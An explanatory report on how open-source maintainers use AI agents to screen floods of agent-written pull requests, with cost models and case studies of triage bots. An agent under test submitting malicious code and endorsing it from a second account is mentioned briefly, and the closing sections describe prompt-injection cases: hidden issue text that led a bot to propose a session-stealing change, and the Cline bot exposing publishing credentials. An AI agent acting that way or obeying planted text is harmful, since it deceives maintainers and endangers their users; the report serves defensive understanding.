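# Using AI agents to handle floods of submissions from other AI agents

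## What agent floods are and how receivers began to answer them with agents

Open-source software projects publish their code and invite strangers to propose changes to it. By 2026, these proposals were often both written and first read by AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Val Alexander, who helps maintain OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that people run on their own devices, described the routine in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, from the code-hosting company GitHub. After an agent writes and submits a change, Alexander presses a button, and GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, reviews the change and explains what each file means and how it has changed.

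An agent flood begins when agents produce more submissions than the people who must judge them can read. The submissions may be good, bad or mixed. The sender is the person or agent who submits, and the receiver is whoever has to judge the submissions. A defending agent is one that the receiver runs to sort, test, answer, reject or repair submissions. Copilot is Alexander's defending agent.

### Receivers, and what used to protect them

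A maintainer looks after a software project by reading bug reports, deciding which changes to accept, and dealing with the consequences of those decisions. Most maintainers are volunteers. A content moderator decides which posts on a platform break its rules. A peer reviewer, usually a researcher working unpaid, reads a paper submitted to a journal or conference and advises the editors on whether to publish it. All three judge material they did not ask for, and other people determine how fast it arrives.

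Code changes mostly arrive as pull requests. A contributor without the right to alter a project copies it, edits the copy and asks the maintainers to pull the edit in. The maintainers discuss the request and then accept (merge) or close it. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five jobs that a pull request does. It groups changes so that maintainers can test and merge them together, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why a change went in, records who proposed and approved it, and lets outsiders contribute. A defending agent can take over the inspection, but it can't so easily take responsibility for what is merged. Responsibility for changes came up as a problem in seven of the nine maintainers' policies and statements that Treude and Baltes examined.

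For decades, the effort of writing a submission limited how many people sent one. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how, in the days of mailing lists, a would-be contributor had to subscribe, learn the customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee quality, but it meant that most people who submitted something had engaged with the project and spent their own time before asking for anyone else's. The effort therefore also told the maintainer something about the sender. A pull request that takes seconds to generate neither limits volume nor provides that information. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, now close pull requests from anyone they have not vouched for. When they introduced the policy, they wrote that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions.

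The old barrier to contributing also kept out people with good ideas, and the pull request succeeded partly because it lowered that barrier. GitHub points out that well before generative AI, automated scanners were sending maintainers waves of reports, and Mozilla and GNOME, two large open-source projects, had built formal sorting systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering.

### How large the floods are

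Agents opened 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the podcast *AI & I*, which interviewed the company's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. (In June the figure was still being cited as the current monthly rate, and Treude and Baltes give it as June's.) By September the count was 110 million, about six times March's, and agents' share of all pull requests had risen from 17% to more than 40%, according to GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In February, GitHub (2026) had already concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time.

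Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the count is a minimum, because it covers only agents that leave a detectable trace. In March, detected agents opened 17 million pull requests, or 17% of the total, which implies about 100 million in total. In September, they opened 110 million, or just over 40%, which implies at most 275 million in total. Pull requests with no detected agent therefore rose from about 83 million to perhaps 165 million. Unmarked agents probably account for part of that rise, though people may also have opened more pull requests.

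Most of this is not a flood in the sense above, though. The totals generally include private repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), and many agents submit work to the person who started them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, makes most changes to personal projects by asking Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, to open pull requests. In such cases, sender and receiver are on the same side. The figures for public projects are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found agents' marks on 21% of a sample of public pull requests through the end of October. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million repositories and found that the agent share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Even these samples must include many maintainers working with their own agents.

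The best figure for what a single project faces is a rough estimate from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, which works on the security of open-source software. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. If each report takes a maintainer two hours, the low end of Robinson's range, a hundred reports take five weeks of full-time work. This is one well-placed person's estimate, and the hundreds apply only to the worst-hit projects. It still describes a flood better than the 110 million does, because it shows how much of maintainers' time the reports would take.

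### Three kinds of flood

What a receiver should do about a queue like that depends on what is in it.

If most submissions in a flood are worthless, the receiver needs a quick way to reject them. In March 2026 Jannis Leidel announced that Jazzband, a collective that let every member change its Python projects directly, would close, and wrote that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests met project standards. curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports for similar reasons. At one in ten, even a crude filter saves a lot of reading, but it may also reject the one good submission. A worthless submission is weak evidence of bad intent. GitHub believes that most contributors act in good faith and want to help, to learn or to have something to show an employer.

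Hostile submissions need a different defence, because a single one that gets through can do more harm than a large number of useless ones. Filtering for quality gives little protection, since attackers have good reason to make their submissions look excellent. An attack may also target the way maintainers judge contributors instead of the code. OpenClaw displayed badges for the number of changes a contributor had merged, and maintainers treated them as a sign of trust, so people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect merges. In July 2026 an agent that the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real project and endorsed it from a second account. Receivers therefore have to check senders' identities and limit what any accepted code can access. They also have to protect the defending agent, because it reads whatever the attacker writes and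 may take a planted sentence as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

A flood can also consist of sound submissions that are too numerous for the receiver to handle. A better filter doesn't help, because they all deserve to pass. AI World found that the share of contributions rejected fell as the share from agents rose, which fits a flood of decent work, though it would also fit maintainers growing more lenient or merging more of their own agents' output. At OpenClaw, according to its chief architect Vincent Koc, a good proportion of the merged first-time contributions came from people who are not developers and had a specific problem to solve. The security company Aisle used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library on which much of the internet depends. The project loses useful work whenever a maintainer closes such a submission for lack of time. The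 receiver needs more capacity to judge submissions, an order of priority, or a limit on how many each sender may have open at once.

All three arrive in one queue. OpenClaw's maintainers received submissions from non-developers with useful fixes, from badge collectors, and from contributors with several hundred pull requests open at once, produced by what the maintainer Josh Lehman called "automated software factories". Receivers can't tell them apart without reading the submissions, and they don't have the capacity to read them all.

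### The first defending agents

OpenClaw responded by using agents to review every pull request and every issue (a bug report or request). Its creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote in a post quoted by Reece (2026) that the project constantly runs about 100 copies of Codex in the cloud to do this. According to OpenClaw's *clawsweeper.bot* (2026), the project's ClawSweeper tool goes through all open items weekly, leaves a single lasting comment on each and proposes closing an item only when the evidence is strong. On 1 May 2026, OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) listed 7,685 open review records across three repositories and 7,634 fresh reviews from the previous seven days. The agent was apparently rereading almost the whole backlog every week, a task volunteers would be unlikely to take on. These counts don't show how many of the reviews were correct. Steinberger also described the project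 as an attempt to learn how people would build software "if tokens don't matter", but most projects have to consider the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, measured how common this is elsewhere by searching public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that agents leave. They identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had an AI review. In most of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the pull request. The products differed in 45,269 cases, most often with Codex writing and Copilot reviewing. Across all cross-product pairs, the median wait for a first review was 1.2 minutes. The practice was almost nonexistent in the first quarter of 2025, with 57 cross-product cases and 40 same-product ones. By the third quarter,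 there were 25,492 cross-product cases and 57,080 same-product ones.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives a much higher proportion. It covers 9,616 agent-written pull requests, all from repositories that also had human-written ones. Nearly 70% showed no human participation, meaning that either nobody had recorded a review or only agents had. Among those with any review, 58% were reviewed only by agents. The two studies sample different repositories, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb treat their counts as lower bounds because the counts miss any reviewer without a signature. The true figure for public projects therefore probably lies between the two and depends heavily on which projects are included. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026)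 describes the same change in the research on human review, with people often steering or supervising the agent instead of examining the code independently.

Receivers can also respond to floods without using agents. In the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, projects most often reported restricting who may submit.

### An arms race, perhaps

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think that what is happening to software is also happening to nearly every institution that takes submissions. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) starts with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result. Newspapers, courts, legislators,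 employers and academic conferences have received similar floods. Some stopped taking submissions for a while, as *Clarkesworld* did, and others use AI to judge what AI may have written. Schneier and Sanders call these arms races, in which both sides use the same technology against each other. They don't expect the receivers to win, and write that the defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy". Capable models already run on a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Schneier and Sanders also doubt that any editor or tool can keep telling machine prose from human prose.

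Schneier and Sanders also give the best argument against treating the flood as purely harmful. Rich and powerful people have always been able to hire someone to write for them. AI now gives the same help to scientists whose first language isn't English, job applicants and citizens writing to legislators. It also lets a lobbyist write as a thousand invented citizens. Schneier and Sanders distinguish assistance from fraud, and a receiver who rejects whatever looks machine-written will turn away the people AI has newly helped to take part, along with the frauds. OpenClaw's maintainers reached much the same view from experience. "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not", Steinberger said. They want to see that the contributor has thought about the feature, and they ask for screenshots, evidence of testing and the transcript of the conversation with the agent.

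The prediction that receivers can't win is most convincing where they try to detect AI authorship. It is weaker where they can check the submission itself. Receivers can test a program regardless of who wrote it, but they have no such tests for a short story. Schneier and Sanders's evidence of arms races is a list of places where both sides use AI. The list doesn't establish that each side automates further because the other did, which an arms race requires.

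This is escalation, meaning that each side's automation gives the other more reason to automate further. When senders automate, receivers have more to read, so an agent that reads for them saves more time. The effect in the other direction is much less obvious. When receivers automate, a sender might respond by submitting more, since each attempt is now less likely to succeed, or by using an agent to learn what the judging agent accepts. But if the receiver's agent rejects junk quickly and reliably, a sensible sender will submit less of it because it rarely gets through. An agent that accepts good work within minutes could also attract more good work, which would raise volume without hostility on either side.

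Growth in both agent submissions and agent reviews isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because both may have the same cause. GitHub linked the surge that began around June 2026 to better models, better tools and more work running in the cloud, without singling out any one of them, and all of these make reviewing easier as well as writing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that among pull requests that got a review, 53% of human-written ones had only agents as reviewers, compared with 58% of agent-written ones. So those repositories would have a good deal of automated review even without an agent flood. Escalation has to be tested for case by case, and the best evidence will be whether senders changed what they sent because a machine had begun to judge it, as email spammers had a long time to do.

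## Who pays: the cost of producing and of judging a submission

Let c be the cost of producing a submission, v the value of success to the sender, and p the chance of success. A sender who weighs only these will submit when p·v exceeds c. Success may bring a bounty, a line on a CV or just a working program, so v is rarely a sum of money, but giving it a dollar value shows how agents change the decision. Suppose an accepted fix is worth $100 to someone who would spend $60 worth of time writing it. That person needs a better than 60% chance of success. If an agent writes the fix for 50 cents, any chance above 0.5% is enough.

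The receiver pays to judge the fix, so that cost doesn't affect the sender's decision to send it. If judging costs $30 and the sender had to pay that too, the fix would be worth sending only if its chance of success were above 30.5%, rather than above half a percent.

Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that a one-sentence prompt can now generate enough code to overwhelm a reviewer. Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, a data-query engine, where some contributors have sent ten or more pull requests in a day. When Lamb comments on one, the answer often arrives within minutes and looks like unedited AI output. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, also describes people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever comes out. Each round therefore takes the sender almost no effort, while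 the maintainer has to read again. The average increase in rounds is modest, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### What a defending agent saves

If each submission costs r for a person to judge, a receiver who reads all N submissions pays N·r. If a defending agent first screens every submission, at a cost of *a* each, and passes a share q (the pass-through rate) to a person, the receiver pays N(a + q·r).

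Suppose r is $30 (half an hour at $60 an hour), a is $0.50 and q is 0.2. The cost per submission falls from $30 to $6.50. If volume then rises above about 4.6 times its old level, the receiver pays more in total than it did before using the agent. Total human reading time exceeds its old level once volume is more than 5 times (1/q) what it was.

With q at 0.6, each submission costs $18.50. If the number of submissions grows just over 1.6 times, the saving is gone, and at about 1.7 times people are reading as much as they did before. According to the figures Rojas used, pull requests of all kinds on GitHub grew by up to 2.75 times between March and September 2026. A receiver whose queue grew that much would still be much better off with q at 0.2, but clearly worse off with q at 0.6.

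If people must judge everything worth accepting, q can't fall below the share of submissions worth accepting. At Jazzband, where one AI-generated pull request in ten met the standard, a good agent might get q down to 0.2 or less. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of agent-written fixes were rejected, so even an agent that predicted every rejection would have to send about 54% to people. That sample probably includes many people working on their own projects, and strangers' work may be rejected more often. Still, 0.6 is a realistic value of q for a flood of mostly decent work, and the agent saves little in that case.

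The example also assumes that all submissions take equally long to judge. Suppose instead that 80 in every 100 are junk that a maintainer can dismiss for $10 each, and the other 20 need careful reading that costs $110 each. The average is still $30. If an agent removes exactly the 80 junk submissions, the maintainer still has to read the other 20, so the cost per submission falls only to $22.50. A one-third increase in submissions would cancel the saving.

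### What judging costs in practice

For security reports, r is far above $30. Robinson told Axios that each report takes two to eight hours, which costs $120 to $480 at the same notional $60 an hour. An ordinary pull request usually takes less time, but rejecting one still takes work. According to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, the median fix that failed because of its implementation had 103 changed lines to read, and even fixes for irrelevant tasks drew a median of three comments before rejection.

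Review effort also falls very unevenly. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests that Codex, Claude, Devin and Copilot had opened in 2,807 public repositories. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and labelled the top fifth "high cost". They then trained a model to identify these at submission, using details such as the number of lines changed and the types of file. Given one high-cost pull request and one other, the model ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, or 83% in repositories it hadn't seen. The top fifth of its ranking contained 69% of the high-cost pull requests. A model that used only the descriptions did barely better than chance.

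A receiver can therefore spot submissions that will be expensive to review almost for free, before paying for a language model to read anything. But these submissions aren't necessarily bad. Dao and colleagues recommend quickly rejecting complex pull requests that come without a plan, which could also remove a large and valuable contribution that its author explained poorly.

The phrase "attention tax" comes from the same study and refers to the attention maintainers lose when they give feedback and the agent never follows up. Dao and colleagues counted a pull request as abandoned if a person had commented on it, no new code followed for more than 14 days, and it ended in rejection. Of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, 3.8% (about 90) were abandoned. For Codex, the rate was 10%. These rates are too low to support the study's claim that agents "frequently fail" at revising their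 work, although the definition leaves out pull requests that stayed open. In the full sample, 28.3% of pull requests merged almost immediately, which can't have taken much of anyone's attention.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports much higher abandonment rates: 35% for pull requests reviewed only by agents and 22% for those reviewed only by people. The 35% figure mostly represents wasted computing, since no human reviewer took part, though it may also reflect which pull requests people chose to ignore. The burden that matters is probably the ordinary work of reading and rejecting submissions.

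### What the agents cost

In GitHub's tests, the median cost of a Copilot review was $0.19, $1.18 or $7.90, depending on the tier (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). At the high end, Anthropic's *Code Review* reports an average cost of $15 to $25 for a review by a team of agents. The table applies these prices to the worked example, keeping r at $30. "Growth" is the factor by which volume can increase before the receiver pays more than it would without an agent.

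| Agent | Cost per review (a) | Total per submission, q = 0.2 | Growth | Total per submission, q = 0.6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $6.00 | 5.0 | $18.00 | 1.7 |
| Copilot Lite | $0.19 | $6.19 | 4.8 | $18.19 | 1.6 |
| Copilot Balanced | $1.18 | $7.18 | 4.2 | $19.18 | 1.6 |
| Copilot Max | $7.90 | $13.90 | 2.2 | $25.90 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic Code Review | $20 (midpoint) | $26.00 | 1.2 | $38.00 | 0.8 |

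A growth figure below 1 means that, from the first day, the agent costs more than it saves. An agent can save money when submissions are expensive to judge. For a security report that costs $480 to judge, a $20 agent with q at 0.2 brings the cost down to $116.

The more expensive tiers don't appear to lower q much either. GitHub estimated that Max, which costs 42 times as much as Lite, caught 67% of issues, compared with 57% for Lite. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. These tools also comment on a pull request without deciding whether to accept it. A maintainer who still reads everything has a q of 1 and also pays for the agent.

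In a public project, an agent that automatically reviews every submission lets strangers spend the receiver's money. If a junk pull request costs 50 cents to produce and $1.18 to review, a thousand of them cost the sender $500 and the receiver $1,180 before anyone has read them. Anthropic limits this risk by never automatically reviewing pull requests from forks, the copies of a project that outsiders use to contribute. Someone with write access to the project has to request each review. This protects the budget, but a person has to look through the queue first. An organisation can also cap its monthly spending, but reviews stop once it reaches the cap, which is most likely to happen during a flood.

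OpenClaw has the largest public bill for this kind of work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Steinberger's team of three spent $1,305,088.81 in 30 days, on 7.6 million requests from roughly 100 copies of Codex. OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, paid the bill. That averages about $0.17 a request, but a request is a single call to the model, and one review can take many calls.

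The money also covered much more than judging submissions. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month* lists agents that wrote fixes, opened pull requests, watched performance tests and listened in on meetings to start work on features that people mentioned. The bill therefore gives only a rough ceiling for the cost of a review. On 1 May, the project's triage bot was producing reviews at a rate of about 33,000 a month. If it kept up that rate and the bill included its costs, the ceiling is about $40 a review.

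Most of the bill was for speed. Steinberger said that turning off Codex's fast mode would have cut it to around $300,000, or $9 a review by the same crude division. The Decoder reports that he said 70% less, which would leave about $390,000. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the remaining cost at $3,000 a month per agent.

### Whether cheaper models close the gap

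Lower model prices reduce both a and c. In the worked example, a free agent would save the receiver another 50 cents out of $6.50. The remaining $6 pays for human judgement, which doesn't depend on model prices. If c fell from 50 cents to 5, a sender with $100 to gain would need only a one in 2,000 chance of success to break even. Cheaper models help receivers more where the agent is still expensive. At a q of 0.2, cutting the cost of the agent's review from $20 to $2 would raise the growth that a receiver can absorb from 1.2 times to 3.75 times, though no price cut could raise it past 5 times.

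Receivers don't always keep the saving, either. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in October that Balanced was the new default level of effort. In GitHub's later tests, Balanced cost six times as much as Lite.

Pricing plans also affect what senders and receivers pay. GitHub (2026) began billing all Copilot plans by usage on 1 June, and a review now uses computing minutes as well as AI credits, so even a receiver with a large allowance will eventually pay more if submissions keep increasing. A sender on a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra for another submission until it reaches the plan's limit. Tom's Hardware estimates that a $200 Codex subscription provides usage that would cost $5,000 to $6,000 a month at OpenAI's developer prices. Receivers can use subscriptions too, but AI companies have less reason to subsidise an agent that runs all day. The Next Web reports that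 Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw and similar agents on flat-rate plans because it considered the demand unsustainable.

Models have become better as well as cheaper. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI, and writes that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This improvement is good for SwiftTerm, but it also means that p has risen while c has fallen, which gives senders two reasons to submit more, and that a larger share of submissions deserves a person's time.

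Better models have lowered r itself in at least one case, described in *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026). Balter maintains a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing software WordPress. Agents took over the chores, and Balter still reads every change, but this takes minutes where it used to take evenings. But the agent works for Balter, who chose the task and knows what the change is for.

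The maintainer has to work out the intent and context behind a stranger's submission. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* collected 195 substantive answers on how communication changes with AI-written pull requests, and 38% of them described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. The same survey asked whether people would accept a change that tidied code without altering its behaviour, had passed the automated tests and came with no further explanation. The share who said they were likely to was 52% for a human's change and 20% for an AI's, though the wording of the AI question probably exaggerated the gap. A defending agent can summarise what a change does, but it is less able to tell the maintainer why a stranger wanted it or whether that person will still be around when it breaks.

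### Money and attention

An hourly rate puts a dollar value on people's attention, but a project can't easily buy more of it. Although the project can buy a thousand more agent reviews tomorrow, it can't get another hour a day from the few people who know the code.

Code review can fall behind even at a company as rich as Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year, changes per developer there rose 51% and lines of code per human-submitted change rose 106%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups have thousands of changes waiting. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) also describes review as a bottleneck, after code output per engineer grew 200% in a year. At both companies, the work comes from their own staff, who have good reason to make it readable.

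The best test of whether an AI reviewer relieves maintainers is *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026). The study compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using Copilot's reviewer with others who hadn't yet, month by month from March 2024 to February 2026. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising.

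Growth of 10% is far below 4.6 times, so it would barely reduce the saving in the worked example. The maintainers' load still rose, probably because Copilot's reviewer removed nothing from their queue and someone still had to decide on every pull request. Each one may have become easier to judge, since pull requests from people merged slightly faster with a Copilot review, but the study doesn't measure hours. Some of the increase could also have come from maintainers switching the tool on because they expected a busy few months. The automated accounts were mostly older programs that follow fixed rules, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of pull requests, so the study provides little evidence of how agents respond to being judged by another agent. The formula treats N as fixed, whereas formal models of screening let volume change in response.

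When reviewers run out of attention, submissions still get some kind of answer. Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe fatigue, shallow reviews and changes that slip through without the human review they wanted. The extra work then falls to whoever has to repair code that nobody on the team fully understands.

The worked example is also misleading for a volunteer, who isn't paid the $30 for reading but does have to pay the agent's fee. If a project gets 100 submissions a month, each takes half an hour to read, and the agent has a q of 0.2, the agent cuts the volunteer's reading from 50 hours a month to 10. At Balanced's price, this costs the volunteer $118, or about $3 for each hour saved, which many would consider a bargain. At Anthropic's average, it costs $2,000, or $50 for each hour of unpaid work saved.

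So most volunteers can afford cheap screening, but an operation like OpenClaw's needs a sponsor. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that coding tools are adding review work while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. In March 2026, the worst floods were still hitting the most popular projects, which have the most people and money to deal with them. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, told Axios that maintainers like him were "all just praying" not to be next.

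## How a defending agent works, and how it can be hijacked

Some projects have built defending agents that do far more than comment on pull requests. These systems, often called software factories, are chains of agents that check a stranger's request, write the code and ask a person to approve the result. Vercel, a cloud company, has one of the best-documented software factories. Its AI SDK, a free toolkit for building AI features into software, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026.

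### One request, from arrival to release

On 24 July, a user asked for a way to block chosen websites when the toolkit searches the web through OpenAI. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) follows this request, issue 17898, through the whole system.

One agent classified the issue as a feature request and posted its reasons in a comment. Another checked whether the feature was really missing by writing a small test program that looked for a blocking option. The program failed because there wasn't one. The same agent then wrote a specification for adding an optional list of blocked domains to the existing search tool and passing the list on to OpenAI. It also confirmed that the change fitted the toolkit's design and wouldn't break programs that already used the toolkit.

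A separate agent wrote the code and opened a pull request. To show that the code worked, it ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked and confirmed that the search couldn't reach the site. A review agent then rated the risk of side effects and the risk to older programs as low, found no risk to performance, and approved the change. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, read the evidence and the code and merged it. The factory then prepared two backports, versions of the change adapted to older releases that people still use. One conflicted with the older code, and the agent pushed a fix 17 minutes later. Grammel merged both.

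The user sent a request without any code, so nobody had to work out what a stranger's code was for. Vercel's own agents wrote the code, and its engineers know how those agents usually perform. In MacManus (2026), *PRs NOT Welcome*, Grammel explains that the team comes to trust an agent setup once it has a record of fixing a certain kind of bug, and that this trust can shorten review. (Some projects go further and refuse outside pull requests altogether.) In the cost formula, the factory mainly lowers r, the cost of judging a change, because a person still reads every change before merging it.

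After about four weeks, the factory was writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests that Vercel merged each week, and it accounted for more than 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August. The factory also wrote over half of the changes merged into one of the older versions. The team used to skip many backports because they took too much effort, so part of the factory's output is extra work that benefits users but didn't save the maintainers time.

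Vercel has a commercial interest in these results. The factory runs on its products, and the article ends with an offer to deploy a similar one. Vercel also had no control group, so some of the fall may have come from the team paying more attention to the backlog. Grammel and Dodds don't report how many issues the factory closed wrongly or how many hours it saved. They also don't say what happened to the backlog of almost 800 pull requests, although pull requests had surged after Anthropic released a stronger model.

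### Closing items without a person

OpenClaw's ClawSweeper has a narrower job than Vercel's factory. It closes issues and pull requests that meet certain conditions. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *clawsweeper* documentation listed ten permitted reasons for proposing a closure, including that the project already has the feature, the bug no longer occurs, the item duplicates another, the item makes no sense, or an outside contributor has abandoned a pull request for more than 30 days. Items that fit none of the ten reasons stay open. When the tool reviews a single new item and acts at once, it can by default use only three of the reasons: the change already exists, the item is a duplicate, or the pull request consists mostly of unrelated or unmergeable changes.

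The agent that reads an item can't close it. It writes a report, and an ordinary program with fixed rules decides whether to act on the report. Before closing anything, this program fetches the item's current state from GitHub. It stops if anything except the tool's own comment has changed since the review, or if the item has a protective label. It also leaves maintainers' items open unless the project already contains what they asked for. Before closing one pull request as a duplicate of another, it checks that the other one is fit to merge. That rule helps against OpenClaw's badge collectors, because a poor copy can't displace the original.

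The reading agent also has no credentials for changing anything on GitHub, because the system creates those only after the agent has finished running. While running, the agent can only read from a short list of websites, so a hijacked agent would have trouble sending stolen information anywhere. A second bot, Barnacle, handles the easy cases with fixed rules and no language model. According to OpenClaw's guide for contributors, Barnacle may label, comment on or close pull requests that have an almost empty description or no useful evidence.

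OpenClaw (2026) created ClawSweeper's public repository on 23 April. Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reported that the tool ran up to 50 copies of Codex at once and closed about 4,000 issues in one day. The project's early dashboard, quoted by the unofficial blog Remote OpenClaw, recorded 3,907 items closed by the tool, which supports the total but not the claim that it took one day. By 1 May, OpenClaw's dashboard listed 15,595 closed items, including items that people closed themselves.

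These figures don't measure how many closures were correct. Some evidence comes from Next.js, a web framework that Vercel also maintains. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an agent that spent an average of 30 minutes investigating each open issue. It searched past changes, tried to reproduce the bug on current versions and looked for evidence against its own conclusion. The agent couldn't comment on issues or close them, so maintainers read its evidence and made the decisions. Between 10 August and 4 September 2026, the project closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review, and the backlog fell from 2,244 to 995. The agent judged that 37% of the closed issues were already fixed and 19% were duplicates.

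Anyone who had opened or commented on an issue could get it reopened by replying with a reason within 14 days. Only three of the 1,462 issues were open again by 4 September. Hernanz concludes that most of the decisions were right, which is probably true, but three is a lower bound on the mistakes. Someone who reported a bug years ago may not notice that it has been closed, or may have moved to other software. The 14 days also weren't over for the most recent closures. The number reflects the maintainers' judgement as well as the agent's, so it doesn't show how well the agent would do alone.

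Even so, the method looks better than the one it replaced. Next.js used to close issues automatically after two years without activity, later 18 months, and this closed some reports it should have kept.

### Asking the reporter to test the fix

Astro, another web framework, gets the person who reported a bug to do some of the checking. Phillips's *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count to zero* describes a bot that reproduces the bug, finds its cause, checks whether the behaviour is really a mistake and writes a fix. A separate agent handles each step and passes on a written report. The developers split the work this way because language models tend to force a solution even when there is no bug.

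The bot then publishes a trial version of Astro with the fix and asks the reporter to install it. It opens a pull request only after the reporter confirms that the fix works. The bot marked one July issue "fix verified" after such a confirmation (InfoQ, 2026). Over several months, Astro's open issues fell from more than 200 to about 30. This result has no control group either, and Phillips was writing on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells the computing service that the bot uses.

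Asking senders to confirm that a fix works gives them back some of the work of judging their reports. Someone with a real bug has a good reason to spend ten minutes testing a fix, while a careless sender who never replies takes up little more of the maintainers' time. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that users now verify fixes "before we even look at it".

But a reporter can only tell whether their own bug is gone, and a fix may break something else. At Astro, the bot repeatedly changed one condition in the code that updates a page while a developer is editing it. The change fixed the reported bug but caused new ones that the project's tests didn't catch. The bot stopped making that change after the maintainers added a comment explaining what the condition was for. Confirmation also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can lie, or a sender whose own agent automatically replies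 that the fix works.

### How text can hijack an agent

All of these agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, because a language model receives a stranger's text in the same form as its owner's instructions. On a public project, an attacker may need only a free GitHub account and the ability to open an issue.

Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several companies. Some attackers hid their instructions in a part of GitHub issues that the site doesn't display but the model still reads. In one case, an attacker disguised the instructions as an ordinary feature request. The bot followed them and proposed a change that could have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. The change would have caused harm only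 if a maintainer or another automated system had merged it.

### The Cline incident

Cline makes a popular open-source coding agent, also called Cline. On 21 December 2025, the company added a bot, built on Claude, to read and respond to new issues. Its official permissions allowed it to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code.

Three other features of the setup gave the bot much more power than this. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. It could run any command on its temporary machine. That machine also shared stored files with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the bot could tamper with those files, wait for the nightly job to use them, and then steal the job's publishing credentials. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), reports that these credentials could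 also publish the main version.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but no one at Cline dealt with the report. Khan published the details on 9 February, and the company removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that someone deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service from which developers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed one still worked. The company had checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all.

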